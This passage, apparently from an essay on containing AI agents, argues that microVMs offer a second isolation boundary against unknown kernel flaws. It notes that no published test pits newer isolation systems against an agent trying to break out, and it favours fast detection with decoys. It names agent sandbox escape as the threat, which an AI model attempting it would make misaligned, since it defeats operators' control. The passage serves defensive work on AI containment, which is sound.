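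Careful configuration isn't enough to protect against an unknown kernel flaw, so the operator needs a second boundary. MicroVMs, which Amazon has run for years, can provide one. Airlock and Omega may improve on them, but nobody has yet published a test of either against an agent trying to break out. The case for faster response is stronger than the case for new isolation technology. Ghifiardi's system used an ordinary open-source decoy to do in less than a second what took OpenAI's staff hours. Providers will find it harder to decide how many honest customers they are willing to interrupt.
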